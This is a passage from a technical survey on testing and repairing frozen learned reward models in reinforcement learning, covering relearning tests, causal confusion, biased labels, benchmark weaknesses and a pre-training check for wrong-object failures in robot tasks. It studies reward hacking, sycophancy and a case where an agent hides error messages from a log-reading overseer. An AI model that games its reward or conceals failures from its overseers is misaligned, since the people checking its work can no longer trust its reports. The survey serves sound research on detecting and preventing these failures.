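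The main experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is for forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. A program labelled 2,000 pairs of clips over 50 rounds, choosing the preferred clip in each pair with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true reward. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 1 million steps in total (20,000 per round) to 8 million (160,000 per round). For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each frozen reward model.

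More training gave the samplers higher true returns and the relearners lower ones. The reason may be which clips were labelled. In an example with 8 million steps, the clips mostly showed high-reward behaviour, whereas in one with 1 million they covered the whole range. McKinney and colleagues think that the reward model overfits to good running when it sees little of the transition from bad to good, and then gives poor guidance to a policy that starts by flailing.

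That explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiment varied the sampler's training time and did not directly vary the mix of clips. In a small gridworld, longer sampler training did not noticeably harm the relearners.

In a second gridworld, reward models assigned false high rewards to places where data were scarce or missing. A wall with a narrow gap divides the 20-by-20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward by staying in the inside room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the reward model had few clips from outside. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The researchers calculated each relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, so the failures came from the false rewards rather than from unlucky policy training.

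An ensemble of five reward models removed these failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Each model was trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their normalised outputs. If the five models' errors in an unvisited cell are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a false peak is less likely to exceed the real reward inside. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five models share. The ensemble barely changed the samplers' performance, so evaluating only the samplers would not have revealed the relearners' improvement.

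There is no evidence yet that either remedy works in larger systems. Both environments have simple true rewards, and a program supplied the labels. Ibarz and colleagues saw relearning failures in Atari games too, but McKinney and colleagues do not know whether the cause is the same. They warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not help at scale.

Later relearning tests gave mixed results. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), policies trained on a reused reward for a simulated walker usually did slightly worse than the policy trained alongside that reward, but for a four-legged robot, some did better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct an existing reward function. The corrected rewards mostly still worked with new random starts and longer training,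 but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, the new policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the correction process had used. A relearning test should therefore last at least as long as the planned policy training.

### Features that merely accompany success

A reward model can rank nearly all its test clips correctly for the wrong reason, a problem known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated tasks, then trained one set of policies on the learned rewards and another on the true rewards.

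| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model predicted a higher return for the worse policy than for the better one. This means the policies had successfully optimised the learned reward, and the problem was the reward itself.

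In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward includes the term −|d|, which falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, but the reward model learned something closer to −d. The two agree when d is positive, and most recorded attempts approached from the front. At d = −0.2, the true term is −0.2 but the learned one is +0.2, higher than the 0 for a spoon at the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

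In the reaching task, high-reward states in the data had slightly faster joint movement, and the policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds absent from the reward model's training data. The policy improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and velocities from the reward model's input. Removing inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the reward depends on the spoon's position and the reward model had learned the wrong relation between the two. Including attempts that overshoot the mouth would help the reward model distinguish a reward that keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth (−d, where d is the signed distance to the mouth) from one that peaks at the mouth (−|d|).

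For scratching, more comparisons, a larger network, cleaner inputs and perfect labels all failed to produce a working policy, even though the inputs contained everything needed to work out whether a scratch had succeeded. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that directly recorded a successful scratch.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this problem to a failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so policies learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. Those policies trained on the true reward, so better data for a reward model would not have helped them. The policy's training levels also need variety.

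### Labels that are wrong in the same direction

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. One chose between clips with Bradley-Terry probabilities, a second gave more weight to the end of each clip, a third flipped 10% of its answers, and a fourth skipped any pair in which both clips were poor. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies trained on their rewards became much worse.

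The labeller who skipped pairs labelled all the others correctly. The resulting reward model did at least as well on the test as one trained on a full set of perfect labels, but the policy trained on its rewards was far worse. Comparing two bad attempts is worth a rater's time because it trains the reward model to give a higher score to the failure that is closer to success.

A bias that many raters share does not average out as random mistakes do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the pooled preference as an average over the states that raters were in when they judged. Suppose raters prefer a soothing answer to a more accurate one 40% of the time when rested and 70% under strain, and half of the labels come from each state. The pooled preference is then 55%, so a Bradley-Terry model scores the soothing answer higher by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, although labels from rested raters alone would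 have put it lower by 0.41. Collecting more labels from the same mix of states would only make the estimate of 55% more precise.

Checking whether raters agree would miss this shift if they all work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose the shift as a hypothesis and have not measured it, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. There is stronger evidence that raters favour answers they agree with. Shapira and colleagues analyse that bias for a reward model with unlimited data, so they attribute it to the preferences themselves and not to a poor fit. They take this as support for labels based on explicit rules or on other models' judgements.

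Such labels have biases of their own. Relabeling a sample with a different group of raters or a different method can reveal a bias that the original raters share. It also helps to record who made each comparison and when, because that information is hard to recover after the model is frozen.

### Inputs that do not show the outcome

Even correct labels are of little use if the reward model's input leaves out what the labels depend on. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's input but kept labels that depended on it. Success fell from 97% to 4% because the policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without food information in its own input, so only the reward model needed that information.

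Developers should choose the reward model's inputs separately from the policy's. A camera above the shelf may be useless for controlling a robot arm but be the only one that shows whether the cup is upright. Adding every available sensor would not solve this, because irrelevant inputs caused the spinning arm.

Labellers sometimes cannot see enough of what an agent did to judge it correctly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses simple constructed examples in which a software agent installs programs and a person judges it from a log file. The agent can hide error messages, and if the person is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, hiding them is the best policy under the learned reward. In another example, the agent does worse than it could because it chooses its behaviour to keep the person from underestimating it. A test that runs the installed program would fix both problems,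 but having more raters read the same log would not.

### Inferring rewards from unlabelled feedback

People's reactions to a system, such as sighing at a smart speaker or asking a chatbot the same question again, often come without reward labels. In interaction-grounded learning, which Xie and colleagues introduced, the system observes a context x, takes an action a and receives feedback y. It never observes the reward r, which is 0 or 1, so it has to learn a reward decoder that infers r from y.

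Inferring rewards from unlabeled feedback requires assumptions. If the feedback only repeats the context and the action, it adds no information about the reward. Even informative feedback does not show which reaction means success, because swapping all the reward values of zero and one would produce the same observations.

Xie and colleagues assume that, once the reward is known, the feedback carries no further information about the context or the action. The decoder's mistakes then affect all policies alike. Let V be a policy's true success rate, and let Δ be the decoder's average output after successes minus its average output after failures. Compared with a baseline policy,

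gain in decoded reward = (V(policy) − V(baseline)) · Δ

If Δ is positive, even an inaccurate decoder ranks policies correctly on average. The system chooses the policy and the decoder together to maximise this gain.

A reversed decoder makes Δ negative, so a policy worse than the baseline also produces a positive gain. The baseline must be bad enough to rule this out. Random guessing among ten digits succeeds 10% of the time, so a perfect policy with a perfect decoder gains 0.9, while an always-wrong policy with a reversed decoder gains only 0.1. With two options, both gain 0.5, so the gain can't distinguish them.

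Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The system guessed the digit in an image and received a picture of a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% when it observed the reward directly.

The method fails when the feedback also depends on the action. In an example adapted from *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022), a policy chooses among ten options, and the feedback is the number of the chosen option, plus 1 if the choice was right. The best policy produces every feedback value equally often, just as random guessing does, so no decoder can score it any higher. A policy that always picks option 1 receives a feedback of 1 in 90% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing, so a decoder that treats 1 as success gives this useless policy a gain of 0.8.

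Their solution is to learn a separate decoder for each action, which requires knowing in advance whether a baseline policy does well or badly with that action. They tested it on simulated brain scans of a person who imagines one of three numbers and then sees the system's guess. The scans mix the person's response to seeing the guess with their judgement of it. The original method stayed at chance, about 33%, while the new one reached 89% with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise.

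Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, found that noisy feedback also degrades the original method. They train the decoder so that, given the decoded reward, the feedback carries as little information as possible about the context and action. With 10% noise, accuracy was between 65% and 74% but varied widely between runs. As with the spinning arm, extra inputs gave the model more ways to be wrong. Without noise, accuracy was 82% when the decoder received only the feedback and 63% when it also received the context and action.

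### A decoder that underestimates on purpose

The same words can also express delight from one user and irritation from another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, let the feedback depend on the context, which includes the user. They assume only that the feedback does not depend on the action, given the context and the reward.

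Their system first acts at random and learns to predict, from the context and the feedback, which action it took. Suppose there are five actions, and the best succeeds 90% of the time and each of the others 10%. The success rates add up to 1.3, so after a success, the probability that the system took the best action is 0.9/1.3, or 69%, and the probability for each other action is 8%. After a failure, it is 3% for the best action and 24% for each of the others. A probability near 69% for the action taken therefore suggests success.

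The decoder gives a full reward only above a threshold, here 69%. It counts every success of the best action and ignores the occasional successes of the others, whose decoded value is 0 instead of 0.1. In the ideal case, it never overestimates any policy and is exact for the best one. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest decoded reward and π* the truly best policy. Then

true value of π̂ ≥ decoded value of π̂ ≥ decoded value of π* = true value of π*

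so π̂ is also truly best. Underestimating inferior actions costs nothing, while overestimating one could have changed the choice. The guarantee requires that successes are rare enough across actions and that each context has at least one sufficiently good action.

In practice the system has to estimate the probabilities, and a small error near the threshold could switch a reward from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore replace the sharp threshold with a ramp. In the more successful of their two algorithms, the decoder stays fixed after the random phase, and the policy keeps learning from decoded rewards on new interactions. On a digit task with feedback that depended on the image, this version reached 90% accuracy after 60,000 rounds, the first 5,000 random. An algorithm that also fixed the policy after the random phase reached 76%.

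They also trained a system to choose among one good and four bad answers to a question, using only written reactions. The policy improved, and the decoded reward stayed below the true one. But a language model wrote the reactions and a much weaker model wrote the bad answers, so real users would be a harder test. The random phase is also feasible only because there are few actions. A chatbot that writes its own answers cannot try all possible responses equally often.

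In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extend the method to tasks with several steps and one reward at the end. Their system first learns how to reach each possible final state, so that it can collect enough feedback there. In some final states every action has the same chance of success, for example after a conversation has gone irretrievably wrong. The system cannot learn from feedback how good such a state is, so the designer has to supply its value. On two-turn booking dialogues, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

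### What to collect and what to hold out

A useful dataset for the robot that puts a cup on a shelf needs examples of dropped cups, the wrong cup on the shelf, and a cup pressed against the shelf's side, as well as successful placements. Near misses matter most where a success and a failure look alike, because the reward model can learn from them which detail separates the two. Raters should compare failures with each other as well as with successes.

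The dataset should also include rollouts from an untrained policy and from several stages of training, since a new policy will pass through similar behaviour. Early data also help when the available rewards can be exploited. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies tasks in which the observed reward includes a bonus for unwanted behaviour. The experimenters froze a reward model immediately after pretraining, which in the control tasks was a period of random actions. Policies trained on this model matched the true performance of an ideal comparison policy in five of seven tasks, whereas a reward model that kept training would have learned to predict the bonus.

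Developers usually hold out some data to test the reward model, but a random split makes that test too easy. If 5% of the clips show the wrong cup on the shelf, about 5% of the training clips do too, and the test doesn't measure how the model scores kinds of failure missing from the data. A better test holds out a whole type of behaviour, such as every wrong-cup attempt, to check whether the model still scores it below success. Zhang and colleagues, who built the robot reward model ReWiND, similarly used separate sets of failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts, taken from different points in a policy's training. Developers can return the held-out behaviour to the training data before they freeze the model, but they then need another unseen type to test the final version.

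## Testing the reward model before training the policy

Developers usually test a finished reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response or rollout higher. The test takes little compute because it needs no policy training, but it covers only pairs that the developers chose.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

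Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same language model by flipping different shares of the training labels at random. Each of the ten then stood in for the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the substitute's accuracy with

(true reward gained by optimising the substitute) / (true reward gained by optimising the true reward)

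On prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of n responses, and 0.61 when the researchers trained a policy with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, without a KL penalty. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality, even though the models differed only in random label errors, which are usually the least harmful kind.

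For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the test compared very good responses with middling ones. For picking the best of n, comparing middling responses with poor ones worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-n does, so the reward model's accuracy on very good responses matters more. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67.

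Mathematics allows a cleaner test because the true reward is whether the answer is right. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) scored 14 public reward models on 16 test designs and compared the scores with a measure of over-optimisation. The measure uses two curves, which show how the predicted reward and the true reward change as the reward model picks from more answers, up to 1,024. It is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true reward's curve, so 0 means perfect agreement. It predicted the results of PPO well, but computing it takes over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so the aim was to find a test that needs fewer.

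One test design copied RewardBench's mathematics section, which pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from a version of GPT-4 not trained on human feedback. Its scores explained at most 3% of the variation in over-optimisation between reward models. The best design explained 84% to 94%, using three right and three wrong answers from a variety of language models and counting a success only if every right answer outscored every wrong one. Length probably explains part of the difference between the two designs. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

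RewardBench2, a later benchmark, has similar weaknesses. *UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled text for surface features that give away the label, and reports several in this benchmark. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal identified the label with a precision of 1.00. Markdown headers helped predict the label in the factual questions, as did a teacherly opening phrase in the mathematics questions. A reward model that had learned only these cues would score well on part of the benchmark, and a policy trained on it would learn to produce them.

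The choice of test prompts also matters. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was much more useful for choosing a reward model than accuracy on RewardBench2. Accuracy on the benchmark's prompts correlated negatively with the trained policy's performance.

Accuracy on human preferences is still useful. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, fitted a model that predicts the performance of trained language models from tests of their reward models that take little compute, and this accuracy was the best predictor. It can help developers discard poor reward models, but a single score doesn't show which failure training will make more common. Designing a test to fit one measure can also make it worse at predicting other results. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the designs that tracked over-optimisation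 most closely predicted PPO results less well than some others (0.74 against 0.83 of the variation), because the measure of over-optimisation depends on the optimisation method.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The most detailed study of testing a reward model before training the policy comes from robotics. Luo and colleagues examined cases in which the reward model separates successes from failures well and the policy's success rate rises during training, but the policy also learns to act on the wrong object.

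In the first task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a failed rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls that drawer more than 20 mm further. In the second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or a slightly different red, lies nearby. Stacking the decoy instead counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator records the positions of all objects, so the researchers could label every rollout exactly. The reward models had no access to those records.

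The main reward model was Robometer, which takes eight camera frames and the written instruction and returns a probability of success. The researchers froze it and used its output at the last frame as the reward for the whole attempt. They trained a diffusion policy, a network that produces short sequences of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They used PPO to adjust about 252 million of its parameters over 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. Control runs differed only in the reward, which was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

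The researchers did five training runs with each reward, all starting from a policy trained only on demonstrations. They then tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions. They also ran the initial policy and three policies per reward on a physical robot in a matching drawer setup, with 120 trials per condition and no further training.

| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong object, robot |
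|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. The control raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs and in three more on a second machine. On the robot, they were 14.2 points more common after training on Robometer than after training on true completion (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). The effect is therefore real on hardware, but its size is uncertain.

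The problem also occurs with rewards other than Robometer's final score. Three runs with another frozen visual model, RoboReward-8B, raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6 points. Three runs with Robometer's published training recipe, which also rewards progress during the attempt, gave similar results. The Robometer policies' KL divergence from the initial policy was close to that of the control policies, so the problem is not explained by the Robometer policies moving further from where they started.

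For five runs from another initial policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards, the researchers compared results from the same starting conditions before and after training. Most of the new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Of those attempts, 189 became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Only 45 former successes became wrong-object failures.

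### An accurate average with a blind spot

Robometer also looked accurate overall on the initial policy's rollouts, but it was hardly better than guessing at telling successes from wrong-object failures. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.850 across all failures and 0.539 against wrong-object failures alone. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

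The overall figure compares every success with every failure, so it is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-object failures and N for all other failures. Then

AUROC(S, all failures) = λ · AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(S, N)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The initial policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong object, so λ = 0.17. With an AUROC of 0.914 against the other failures,

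0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened in the runs from the second initial policy. Over 20,992 rollouts, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but against wrong-object failures it was 0.372, which means Robometer usually scored the failure above the success. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

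To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored old rollouts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does use the text. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one. The model recognised that a drawer was being opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. Subtracting the score for the wrong drawer's instruction from the score for the right one made the ranking worse, placing successes below failures on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

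### A check that needs only the untrained policy

By the tilt formula, an outcome at first becomes more common if it outscores, on average, the outcomes it can replace. The drawer task meets this condition easily. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.61, just below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall average of 0.32. This leads to a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation's starting conditions.
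2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they compete with.

The last step requires some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other outcome, so the comparison is with all rollouts. On the stacking task, the initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, the policy mostly went to the same place and stacked whichever cube was there. A wrong stack therefore mainly replaces a correct one, so the comparison is with successes.

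The stacking task was the strictest test because the researchers committed to a prediction for each of three arrangements before training. Robometer gave higher scores for taking a cube from the second position than from the first, whichever of the two reddish cubes it was. The researchers therefore predicted more wrong stacks when the target was in the first position and the near-red decoy was in the second. In that arrangement, training on Robometer's rewards raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. With the two cubes swapped, the researchers predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

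In the third arrangement, the target was again in the first position, but the decoy was near-red in half of the attempts and blue in the other half. Robometer scored blue stacks very low. The policy chooses the same position for both colours, so the researchers pooled the scores and predicted that wrong stacks would not increase for either colour. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero. In both successful arrangements, the policy correctly stacked the target in at least 84% of attempts. That doesn't show it had learned to recognise the target, since always reaching for the position with the higher Robometer score would produce the same result.

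The prediction depended on the choice of comparison group. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average, below the 0.73 for correct stacks but above the overall average of 0.34. Anyone who compared wrong stacks with the overall average, as in the drawer task, would have predicted an increase that did not occur.

In these experiments the check needed 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In simulation, labeling takes no human effort. On a physical robot, a person would have to watch the videos. That is practical for one pass of the initial policy, but having to do it throughout training would defeat the purpose of a learned reward. The check also gave the right result on the 120 hardware trials of the initial policy, where wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 overall. The difference was clear even though there were only ten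 such failures.

### Repairing the reward by resetting the scene

If the check flags a reward model, the reward has to change, because slower or gentler training will not fix the problem. In the drawer runs, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Luo and colleagues remove the credit that a policy gets for moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention. After an attempt ends, they load the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames and return every unmentioned object to its starting position, leaving the robot and the mentioned objects as they were. They then render the images again and pass them to the same frozen Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show it moving its arm in front of an unchanged cabinet.

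On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. In three training runs on this reward, success rose by 14.1 points, matching the control, with no clear increase in wrong-object failures. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had reached 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. The drawer policies also worked on the physical robot, with wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

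In one control experiment, rendering the images again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the improvement comes from the reset. In another, a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved by more than 1 mm failed on the drawer task. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer, and training on the rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

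The method needs no labels, but it does need a simulator, because a physical robot cannot return to a moment in the middle of an attempt and photograph the same scene with one drawer closed. The trained policy can still work on a physical robot, as the drawer trials show, if the simulation is close enough. The method also corrects only one type of error. If the instruction mentions a cup and the cup is pressed against the side of a shelf, the reset would leave it there and the reward model would keep overrating it.

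As an alternative, the researchers trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer rollouts, including some from policies that had exploited earlier rewards, and multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's output. Training the second initial policy on this reward raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier alone did just as well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit in this case.

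### The check's record and its limits

The table shows all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues compared the check with full training. The scores are averages over the initial policy's rollouts.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Competing score | Predicted change | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.32 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | increase | 14% → 26% |
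| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy, Robometer* | 0.70 | 0.34 | increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, scene reset | 0.19 | 0.27 | none | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | none | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | none | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, scene reset | 0.01 | 0.55 | none | 20% → 0% |

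*Prediction made after training.

All nine predictions were correct when checked against runs on the true reward, and seven of them were made before training. That is a strong record for a test that takes so little compute, but it covers only two tasks, one type of failure and one research team.

A larger set of simpler experiments supports the underlying rule. In these, the policy's network stayed fixed, and training only chose among 24 preset noise patterns that determine how the robot moves. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. In the drawer settings with Robometer, an outcome's average score minus the overall average predicted the changes well (rank correlation 0.80), while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures barely predicted them (0.10). In two of those runs, optimisation was strong enough that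 the policy mostly chose the wrong drawer. In one of the two, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The sizes of the changes are harder to predict when training adjusts the whole network. In the main drawer study, reweighting the initial rollouts gave a predicted increase in wrong-object failures of 7.2 points, but the measured increase was 10.2. For the small classifier used alone, the predicted gain in success was 33 points, about twice the actual gain. These calculations also used the final gain in reward from the finished runs, which developers would not know in advance.

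The check's main weakness is that someone has to name the failure first. It would not have found the wrong-drawer problem if the only labels had been success and failure. For reward models that score text, some tools can suggest candidate failures. *RewardExplainer* (2026) compares altered versions of responses to find features that sway a reward model, and its six candidate biases were specific enough to build corrective training data that improved three reward models. *UNMASK* recovered known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, without instructions to look for them. Both tools work on existing responses, so neither can find a trick that none of those responses uses.

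Rollouts from the initial policy can reveal a problem that is already present, but a clean result doesn't rule out rare failures or ones that training creates later. A failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts has only a 40% chance of appearing among 512 rollouts, and a failure that the initial policy never produces has no average score to check. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when exploitation will take over a training run, notes that a policy with little initial exploitation may discover a trick and amplify it quickly. It also found that the same initial policy can begin to exploit its reward at very different times depending on the training recipe.

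### Testing for sycophancy

The same condition applies to language models. Luo and colleagues build on an analysis of weak optimisation by Shapira and colleagues, who tested the condition for agreement with users' false beliefs. Shapira's team used factual questions with either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to a first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

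They then divided the prompts by whether agreeing with the user or correcting them scored higher, and had a reward model pick the best of N responses from another model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it scored higher and less common on the others, as predicted. This supports the direction of the effect when a reward model selects responses. The evidence for full training is weaker, since it comes from a single comparison in which a model trained with PPO agreed with users more often than its predecessor. The test also used artificially equal numbers of agreeing and correcting responses. It therefore shows which kind scores higher but not how often the policy would produce each, which also affects the size of the change.

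A reward model can score correction higher on average even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons. If a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the average score gap between the agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. Suppose they prefer it 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.20 in each of the nine pairs and −2.94 in the other, so the average is −0.11 and correction scores higher, although a count of wins would favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt judges the responses to it, because that person may share the mistake, but they have not tested this.

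For a reward model that fails the test, they derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from the score of every response that endorses a false belief:

penalty = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r̂/β) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over correcting ones, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. If every agreeing response scored 0.7 and every correcting one 0.6, the agreement penalty would be 0.1, which cancels the difference. Training with this penalty produces the policy closest to what training would otherwise have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the initial one. The penalty needs an automatic detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

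### Forecasting the effect of a revised reward model

Developers who find a fault usually revise the reward model and freeze it again for another run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict what the policy will do differently. Let f be a measurable feature of a response, such as its number of headers, and Δr the new reward model's score minus the old one's. Their forecast is

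change in average f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr)

The covariance compares responses to the same prompt and then averages over prompts. It is positive if the responses with more of the feature gained more from the revision. The factor κ depends on how far training goes. Similarly, in the robot check, if f is 1 for a wrong-object failure and 0 otherwise, its covariance with the score is positive exactly when those failures score above average.

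Suppose the current policy writes four responses to a prompt, two without headers and two with ten each. If revising the reward model leaves the first two scores unchanged and lowers the others by 0.5, the covariance between header count and score change is −1.25, so the forecast is that the policy will use fewer headers. To make this forecast, developers need only samples from the current policy and scores from the two reward models.

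To test the forecast, the researchers built eight reward models with altered preferences for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth model without these alterations served as a placebo. They trained each of six copies of a small language model, all with different histories, separately on each of the nine reward models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. They made all forecasts before the runs. They excluded two of the altered models under a rule set in advance, because responses grew until many hit the length limit.

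For 20 of the remaining 24 combinations of reward model and feature, the forecast had the same direction for all six starting policies, and all 20 forecasts were right. For headers, list markers and length, the covariance explained 82% of the change relative to the placebo. A more obvious method, which deletes a feature from responses and measures how much the score drops, explained 50%. The difference was mostly due to length. A reward model that scores responses higher for having headers also tends to score the longer responses that contain them higher for their length, and deleting the headers does not reveal this.

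The forecast also worked for ordinary upgrades, where the researchers replaced the reward model with one trained on more data or built from a different language model. With κ fixed from the earlier runs, the forecast explained 66% of the change. All of these tests used policies of 1.7 billion parameters in a single setup, so nobody knows how well the method works for much larger models.

Predicting whether a revision reduces exploitation was harder. Wang and colleagues measured exploitation as the gap between the original reward model's score and the average score from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six altered models by their effect on this gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, and the revisions forecast to be best were mostly among the worst. The ordinary upgrades kept their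 order, but the actual ranking of the altered models reversed between these two periods, so a short trial run would have been misleading too.

The reversal seems to be linked to how far the policy moves. The policy moved furthest after revisions that lowered the reward for headers, which it had been using heavily. In a later experiment that also lowered this reward, the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. The covariance had doubled under one KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. They recommend tracking the KL divergence from the starting policy and recalculating the covariance at a checkpoint, because the first forecast reflects only how the policy behaved when they sampled it.

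## Results in games, simulated control and robots

The most direct test of a frozen reward model is to train a policy on it and measure the true reward that the policy earns. The true reward can be read from the score in games, computed in simulators, and measured on robots by having a person count the successes. Some policies trained this way have done as well as policies trained on the true reward. Others have earned impossibly high predicted rewards while their true reward collapsed.

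### Nine Atari games

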